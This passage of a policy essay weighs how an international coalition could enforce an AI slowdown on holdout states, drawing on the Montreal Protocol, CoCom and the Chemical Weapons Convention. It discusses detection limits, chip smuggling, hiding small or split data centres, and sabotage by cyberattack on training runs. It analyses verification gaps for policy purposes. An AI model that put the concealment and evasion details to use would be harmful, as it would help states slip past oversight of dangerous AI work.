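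Outsiders soon lost much of their trade in CFCs. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. Members also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those products from outsiders. They considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A coalition that tried to ban goods designed with forbidden AI would face the same problem, because inspectors could seldom tell from a product which model was used to design it.

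The trade ban exempted non-members that obeyed the limits and reported their data. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* records that members applied this exemption to Colombia. An AI agreement could include a similar exemption for a government that accepted the limits but objected to signing, as India might.

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked best on exporters. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, reportedly in large part to protect those sales. China and India had big home markets, so they had less to fear from the restrictions. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the remedy. The protocol already gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person ten extra years to comply, and their final deadline became 2010. In 1990 members added a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals.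 It started with $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Montreal Protocol took more than twenty years to reach every country, ending with Timor-Leste's ratification in September 2009. That was soon enough for the ozone layer, which was thinning slowly and fairly steadily. Finke points out that AI development is fast and exponential, so an AI agreement would need binding limits from the start.

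### How much CFC leaked?

The staggered deadlines created a black market. After 1995 new CFCs were illegal for most uses in rich countries, but millions of old cars and refrigerators still needed them. Developing countries could still legally make CFCs, and Russia had missed its deadline. Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled ones, which were still legal, or declared that a shipment was only passing through. In Miami, customs officers ranked CFCs second to drugs by value among smuggled goods. Estimates of worldwide smuggling in the mid-1990s range from 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year.

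Police and customs operations made smuggling CFCs riskier, and Russia closed its CFC plants in 2000 with foreign funding. Demand also fell as owners replaced old equipment with models that used other chemicals. Even the highest estimate of smuggling was less than 4 percent of the world's 1986 CFC use, so the ozone layer could recover despite the black market.

A later violation occurred in a member state. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the American agency NOAA, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Their measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia. That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies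 had admitted making insulating foam with CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese officials inspected foam makers and shut down illegal production. Later measurements showed that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level by 2019. Detection took about six years and was possible because the gas eventually reached the open air, where foreign scientists could measure it, but a secret training run leaves no similar trace in the atmosphere.

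### How CoCom kept its members together

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) operated from 1950 to 1994 and grew from seven members to seventeen, including Japan and almost all of NATO. It had no treaty and could not punish anyone. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes an informal promise by members to follow their unanimous decisions. Their representatives met weekly in Paris to consider exceptions for particular sales.

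Any member could block a sale, but members seldom did. Of 1,087 requests in 1977, they rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. A government could also declare a national interest and go ahead anyway, but this happened only about a dozen times in thirty years. Awkward cases often never reached the committee because governments settled them privately or did not submit them.

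American aid first held the group together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Members stayed for almost four more decades, mainly because they agreed that Soviet military power was a threat. A slowdown coalition might likewise be able to start with inducements, but it would probably last only if its members agreed that frontier AI development was dangerous.

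Neutral countries such as Sweden, Switzerland and Austria never joined CoCom. Hanson's *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin* reports that their companies usually complied anyway because they did not want to damage their relations with the United States. In the 1980s the United States offered easier export licences to non-members that adopted similar controls. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* found that the European neutrals had agreed to protect some goods they imported from CoCom members, but usually not goods they made themselves. Mid-sized states might make the same distinction today, promising not to resell chips while refusing to limit their own training runs.

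### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

CoCom's best-known failure began when a Soviet trade agency approached a small Japanese trading company about milling machines. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, sold the agency four of them for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Each was two storeys high and could shape submarine propellers smoothly enough to make them quieter. CoCom banned the sale of machines with three or more axes, and these moved along nine at once. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government it was exporting a permitted two-axis model, and Kongsberg, the Norwegian state-owned company that supplied the computer controls, described them as parts for a simpler machine. Toshiba Machine sold four more machines in 1983, disguised as drilling equipment.

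Accounts of how the sale was discovered differ. In one, an employee of the trading company tried to blackmail his colleagues and then informed CoCom, while in another, the American military noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, so it is unclear how much harm the sale did. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines were running, partly because Soviet spies had learned how easily the Americans could track them.

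Punishment depended on national governments. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from both firms for three years and barred the US government from buying from their parent companies. CoCom's members tightened enforcement that year but shortened the list of controlled products, according to *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*. The National Academies panel had warned that overly broad controls were impractical to enforce and that they encouraged officials and companies to be lax. That warning is a reason to doubt the MIRI draft's export rules, which would cover the processors in ordinary phones.

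### Did CoCom hold back Soviet computing?

The Soviet Union was far behind in computing. It had about 5,500 computers in 1970, compared with 62,500 in the United States, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). In the 1980s, Western experts put its lag in information technology at five to ten years or more, according to the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution*. But historians have not agreed on how much of this lag CoCom caused.

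Many of the causes lay in Soviet policy. In the late 1960s, Moscow decided to copy IBM's System/360, released in 1964. East European officials said that copying a Western product usually took five to seven years. Central planners also rationed the foreign currency that factories needed to buy Western machines, and Hanson treats this rationing as a constraint alongside the embargo.

The Soviet Union got less use out of smuggled computers than it might have. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe how a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer. Galeev and Sastry consider CoCom a success overall, despite its leaks. CoCom probably made advanced computers scarcer and more expensive for a country that was already bad at making and using them. A holdout such as South Korea or the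 UAE would waste far fewer of the chips it obtained, so a coalition should not expect it to fall as far behind.

### Tiered controls on chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members, offers a model for restricting trade without cutting outsiders off from ordinary goods. Rautenbach and Kumar explain in *Chemical Weapons Convention* how the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. The last column below shows how an AI coalition might copy them.

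| Schedule | Example | Rule for sales to non-members | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin | Banned | AI chips and advanced chipmaking machines |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in textile dyeing | Banned since 2000 | Powerful graphics cards |
| 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | Allowed with a certificate naming the end user and use | Processors for phones and laptops |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules gave chemical companies a reason to support membership. The American industry estimated that $600 million of its annual sales could be at risk if the United States stayed out, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC*. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, five days before it took effect. Companies that depend on imported chips might similarly lobby mid-sized governments to join an AI slowdown, if membership left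 them enough profitable work.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules did not persuade every government to join. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed, and Israel signed but has not ratified. Syria joined only in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. International investigators later found that Syria had used chemical weapons again after joining. The convention survived because each attack, however terrible, left the other members able to keep to it.

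### What would carry over to AI?

The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because other chemicals could replace CFCs in keeping food cold and making soft foam. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the replacements. Existing AI models could be an adequate substitute for frontier models for governments that mainly want better hospitals or translation. But the coalition has no substitute to offer a government that wants military superiority, or independence from American and Chinese AI, because that government wants the capability that a slowdown forbids.

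Countries had less reason to cheat on the Montreal Protocol as substitutes for CFCs became cheaper. Under an AI slowdown, the incentive to cheat would grow over time. Better methods would make a forbidden system cheaper to build, and the system would be more valuable because everyone else had stopped. Compensating countries would also be expensive. The protocol's fund has received a few billion dollars since 1991, far less than the €50 billion that Macron wants for European computing.

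The ozone layer responds to total emissions, so the Montreal Protocol could tolerate a few percent of leakage. CoCom could also tolerate some leakage because it aimed to delay an opponent, and each leak only shortened the delay. An AI agreement could tolerate as much only if no single system could cause a catastrophe. Four percent of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 is equivalent to 800,000 H100s. With that much, one holdout could match Grok 4's training compute in under three weeks.

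CoCom's procedures would be too slow for AI. Its members reviewed their lists of controlled products about every four years and needed unanimity to add or remove one. If training methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls 81-fold between reviews. The Montreal Protocol's rule on amendments would work better. A member that rejected new limits on a chemical was treated as a non-member for trade in that chemical. An AI coalition could likewise lower its compute threshold and stop selling chips to any member that refused the new limit.

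Such an embargo would depend on the United States and China trusting each other not to undercut it. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025) describes how Japan, Britain, France and the United States, though allies facing a common opponent, competed in the 1970s to sell to China and gradually relaxed their controls through CoCom so that all of them could. By March 1975, computers were the only one of 42 items that they still controlled more strictly for China than for the Soviet Union. American and Chinese chipmakers would have similar reasons to compete for customers in the Gulf or India, and each government would have to believe that the other was blocking those sales.

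## Could the coalition detect and stop a holdout in time?

If chips reach a holdout despite an embargo, the coalition has to find the project, agree on what it is and stop it before it succeeds. The holdout needs time as well, because it must collect chips, build a site for them, train a model and put that model to use. Once the chips have arrived, the coalition's margin in months is

(B + T) − (D + A)

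where B is the time to build the site, T the time to train, D the delay before the coalition is sure what is happening, and A the time it takes to decide and act. If the result is negative, the coalition is too late.

### How long would a holdout need?

According to Epoch AI figures that Finke cites, the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take 12. A holdout with 100,000 H100s would then need about five months to match Grok 4's training compute, for a total of 9 to 17 months. If the coalition needed three months to recognise the project and four to stop it, it would have two to ten months to spare. A real breakout would probably take longer, because matching Grok 4 would only reproduce an old capability.

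A state that already has a large data centre can skip the construction. South Korea's planned 650,000 H100-equivalents could match Grok 4's training compute in three weeks and that of the largest runs of late 2026 in about seven months. With the same seven-month response, the coalition would be far too late to stop a Grok 4-sized run and would have no margin for stopping the larger one. It would need to decide what happens to such sites before the agreement starts.

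Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement, on the assumption that members can neither prevent nor predict a holdout's build-up of chips. Only about a quarter of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

Whether a four-month notice period for withdrawal is short enough depends on how early members detect the holdout. Suppose the holdout spends four months building and five months training. A great power with a million H100s could do the same training run in two weeks, so to finish no later than the holdout, it would have to give notice by the middle of the fifth month. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, so the great power would have to give notice before the holdout began construction. The draft would also require it to surrender or disable its large clusters as it withdrew.

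A state can also sometimes withdraw under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks a non-member with a realistic chance of overtaking the members is a likely example. But the convention requires that the parties did not foresee the change, which would be hard to argue for a treaty with articles about non-members.

### What can the coalition see from outside?

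The size of a site largely determines whether outsiders can find it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the visible signs of a site disappear as it gets smaller. The last column assumes that training methods do not improve.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible signs | Time to match Grok 4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling plant and power lines, difficult to hide | 5 months |
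| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers, unusual on a building this small | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 40 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | None, since the site fits in a 12-metre container | 400 years |

Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. The researcher Joshua Clymer's program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can reliably find on this one analysis and note that intelligence agencies may do better.

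Scher and colleagues also assume at first that nobody is trying to hide chips. If a government put its chips underground or inside an existing factory, they think the coalition could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity use would narrow the search but not identify the site, because the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. They suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to confirm that it is still a smelter, but a holdout could refuse to let them in.

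Supplier records can give an earlier warning, since the chips have to arrive before anyone can use them. Data centres also need many other specialised parts, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of inspection methods, proposes using suppliers' documents to look for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten find that public information links about 78 percent of the world's AI chips to a named company. They expect investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If one holdout had them all and each was as powerful as an H100, it could match the largest training runs of late 2026 in about five months, although the missing chips are probably spread among many owners.

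Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because training can be split across several sites. By the earlier estimate, ten sites with 5,000 chips each, all too small for satellites to find reliably, could match Grok 4's training compute in about 19 months. Post-training is even easier to hide, because a few thousand chips could do a lot of it in a year.

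Informants are the best source of information on small sites. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international verification at sites of every size down to 16 chips, and their draft would offer informants and their families asylum. They expect some people on a secret project to fear superintelligence themselves. That may be less true in a holdout state, where an engineer could take national pride in the project and see nothing to report.

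### What works only on members?

A holdout has accepted no inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) accordingly separates methods that a government can use from a distance from those that need the other state's consent. Under the MIRI draft, the difference would look like this:

| Source | In a member state | In a holdout state |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Owners declare clusters and sellers open their books | Only exports from member states, without smuggled chips |
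| Satellites | Members promise not to hide anything from them | They need no consent, but the holdout may use camouflage |
| Aircraft | Members can agree to flights | The government can close its airspace |
| Electricity | Utilities share their data | Analysts estimate it from power lines and heat |
| Inspections | Access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year per country | Only by invitation |
| Informants | The law protects them | They may have to flee |

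The draft also encourages members to help find dangerous projects in non-member states but does not require them to, because Scher and colleagues think fear of superintelligence would be reason enough to help.

Many mid-sized states would not hide their data centres. France and the UAE announce theirs, and the coalition can check the announcements against satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found activity at a site in the UAE and at xAI's Colossus that differed from what the companies had said. But satellite images don't show whether the chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. One test in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) flagged 95 percent of disguised training runs within three hours, but it needs power measurements from the site, which a holdout has no duty to provide.

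### How likely is the coalition to find a secret project?

Most published detection figures assume easier conditions than a coalition would face against a holdout. The AI Futures Project estimates that a search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips, but it assumes that the United States and China both cooperate on their own territory. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives the standard aim of nuclear inspections as a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, but those inspectors have legal access to the declared sites. Even if the coalition had a 90 percent chance of detecting each holdout's project, it would have a 59 percent chance of finding all five if five holdouts ran independent secret projects.

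Detection can also come too late. American intelligence officials said in 2008 that Syria had begun building its secret reactor in 2001, but that they had not been confident it was a reactor until 2007. There was still time to act because the reactor had not started operating. In six years, a holdout could finish a data centre and several training runs.

Governments would have to decide how much of this uncertainty to accept. In the test-ban talks of 1963, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and Moscow offered three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much undetected cheating to accept, rather than figures from seismologists. The two sides never agreed on a number, so the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. An AI coalition could make a similar compromise and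 ignore small sites, but those sites would become more dangerous every year as training methods improved.

### From sanctions to air strikes

The MIRI draft lets any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project act against any state, inside or outside the agreement. Except in an emergency, the member should start with trade restrictions, economic sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, it may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by force. It must publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change the government. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

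Sanctions are the least dangerous step but the slowest. A holdout would already be under a chip embargo, so the coalition could only add broader measures, which usually take months or years to hurt an economy. A nine-month project might finish before they did. Sanctions would be more useful while the holdout was still collecting chips.

Cyberattacks could work faster if the attacker already had a way into the system. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that an attacker could succeed without destroying anything, by planting hidden flaws in a training run or merely claiming to have done so. The owner might then be afraid to use the model for anything sensitive. A government that expected such attacks could disconnect the site from the internet and check its staff more carefully.

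On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recounts. When sabotage set Iran back, it made new centrifuges itself. An embargoed holdout could neither make nor buy replacement chips, so a physical attack on its data centres could set it back further, though it might keep spare chips and copies of the model elsewhere. The Amazon attacks show that a much weaker state could retaliate against the coalition's own data centres.

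The draft's definition of a forbidden project presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence, which makes the threat of force less believable. A South Korean company that trained a model with 2 percent more compute than Motif 3 would legally count as trying to build superintelligence. Nobody would bomb Seoul over such a model, and the draft's own requirement of proportionality would forbid it. If the coalition then let many small violations pass, a more dangerous holdout might expect the same treatment. A separate, higher threshold for using force would make the threat more believable.

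### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that fear of sabotage could restrain a race even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they predict that a great power would attack a rival's AI project rather than let it build superintelligence alone. If each side expects this, neither tries to race ahead. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

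Delaney breaks the theory into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives a personal estimate for each:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

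Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that the theory describes what would happen. China might doubt that superintelligence is possible, trust itself to catch up, or fear American retaliation. It would also struggle to specify what would trigger an attack, since AI improves gradually. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter, and that a state can show where its limits are by starting with small attacks.

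Several of these doubts would be weaker against a holdout. Governments that had stopped their own projects would presumably take superintelligence seriously. They would have a definite written limit to enforce, and most holdouts could do less damage in retaliation than the United States could. As an illustration, if the first claim then had a 90 percent chance of being true and the other two had 80 percent each, the product would be 58 percent, which still leaves a large chance that the threat fails.

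Deterrence also works differently when only one side has an AI project to sabotage. In the original theory, both powers are building AI, so each can offer to slow down if the other does. A coalition that has already stopped can't make that offer to a holdout, so it would need to promise something else, such as access to supervised computing or protection against the powers it was asking the holdout to trust.

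### Which holdouts would believe the threat?

A dependent ally, such as South Korea or the UAE, has the most to lose from pressure short of force. American companies could shut down the chips they operate in Abu Dhabi, and Washington could suspend arms sales or threaten to withdraw its troops. The ally might still doubt that Washington would punish it, since Washington came to tolerate the Israeli and Pakistani nuclear programmes. Threatening air strikes on South Korea would add little because they are so implausible, so the coalition should use its economic leverage before the ally finishes training a model.

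Some holdouts would have a protector inside the coalition, as Pakistan would in a dispute with Washington, or Israel in one with Beijing. China could use its veto on the MIRI draft's Executive Council to block a collective decision against Pakistan, and the United States could do the same for Israel. Under the draft, a single member can attack without prior approval, and the others are asked not to treat a justified attack as a provocation. A protector that lost citizens or prestige in the attack might still treat it as one. But the protector also has the best means of stopping the project quietly, because it supplies the holdout's weapons, loans or electricity. A rule that made each great power responsible for the states it protects would therefore be more useful than a general right to attack them.

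A holdout's nuclear weapons would limit the coalition most. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country whose AI gave it vastly superior arms factories could do little to coerce North Korea. A nuclear state can answer any threat by raising the risk of nuclear war if the matter is important enough to it. Fearon was considering what a state with advanced AI could do to others, but a coalition trying to stop Russia would face the same obstacle.

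That doesn't rule out limited attacks. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in 2025 and used them against its airfields, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. In the same collection, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller notes that cyberattacks and sabotage can be hard to attribute, which makes it harder for the target to deter them by threatening to retaliate. But a holdout facing an alliance of the United States and China would have few suspects. North Korea and Russia have few AI chips, and keeping chips from them is safer than any attack. France is a harder case because it has nuclear weapons and wants a gigawatt of computing, so the coalition would have to win it over.

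### Is it legal to enforce rules on a state that never accepted them?

A treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it. The coalition's members can still refuse to sell that state chips, since countries are mostly free to restrict exports for security reasons. But the UN Charter forbids them from using force against its data centres, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

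The MIRI draft relies on self-defence, citing Article 51 of the UN Charter and arguing that the speed of AI may require members to act before an attack occurs. But Article 51 recognises a state's right to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend it only to attacks that are about to happen. A training run that might lead to a dangerous system in two years falls well short of that standard. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack.

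A Security Council resolution would be a much stronger basis, because it can bind every UN member. In 2004 the council required all states to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, whether or not they had signed the relevant treaties. The United States and China could propose similar limits on AI, but they would need Russia, France and Britain to accept them, since each has a veto.

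Legality also matters in practice, because a holdout that considers an attack illegal will claim its own right of self-defence, and neutral states may help it. That could turn a raid on one building into a longer war.

### Would frightened leaders enforce the agreement?

Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence would be willing to use limited force against it. One reader of their draft called it politically "wild" to suppose that signatories could regulate everyone else. A member of the team replied that the agreement would exist only if some leaders were already very worried, so staying outside it would not look attractive. This reply is partly convincing, because a government willing to give up its most valuable industry is unlikely to ignore a neighbour that restarts that industry.

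Yet a pause mainly costs money, whereas an attack could start a war. Suppose a leader gives a holdout's project a 20 percent chance of success, and thinks success would bring a 15 percent chance of global catastrophe. The project then adds 3 percentage points of risk. A strike with a 70 percent chance of stopping it would remove 2.1 points. If the strike carried a 5 percent chance of starting a war half as bad as the catastrophe, it would add the equivalent of 2.5 points, more than it removes, and the leader should not order it. Against a weaker country, with a 1 percent chance of such a war, the strike would add only 0.5 points and would be worthwhile.

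A leader who put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent would strike in both cases. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the team's reply depends on how much the leaders fear catastrophe. A government that joined a slowdown to protect jobs, or to stop its rival from getting ahead, might keep all its commitments at home but be unwilling to risk a war over another country's data centre.

### Could members hide their own work in a holdout state?

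Members could also cheat by working in countries outside the coalition. At home, they would face chip registers, inspections and monitoring of their researchers. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major American and Chinese AI companies, but those auditors would have no access to a laboratory abroad that the companies did not officially own. This is why the MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that members would move forbidden research to non-member countries.

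The United States or China could easily disown a project it ran abroad. An American intelligence agency could fund a laboratory in the Gulf through private investors, send retired engineers to work there and let local officials claim it as a national programme. China could do the same in Pakistan. Even if neither government did this, each would have to explain why its partners had more chips or better researchers than expected.

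The MIRI draft's ban on assisting forbidden research would cover such projects, and each state would be responsible for its own part of a multinational project. Supplier records might show that the chips had passed through a member state, and interviews might reveal that its researchers had changed jobs. MIRI answers the objection that countries would simply cheat by arguing that large secret projects would be hard to hide, mainly because of supply records and data centre monitoring. Both give much less information about a state that lets no inspectors in.

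Suspicion might not end the agreement at once. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, described earlier, Beijing could be 80 percent sure Washington was racing and still do better by holding back. But that result assumes racing is nearly as bad for the winner as for the loser. A government that thought it could win safely would tolerate much less suspicion.

The two powers could reduce the suspicion by investigating outsiders together, and by agreeing that forbidden work done abroad with a member's money, chips or citizens counts as that member's violation. The draft gives both of them everything its technical body learns but doesn't require them to share what their own spies find. If American intelligence discovered a secret laboratory in South Korea, Washington could deal with it privately to spare an ally embarrassment. If Beijing later found the same laboratory, it would have good reason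 to suspect that the project had been American.
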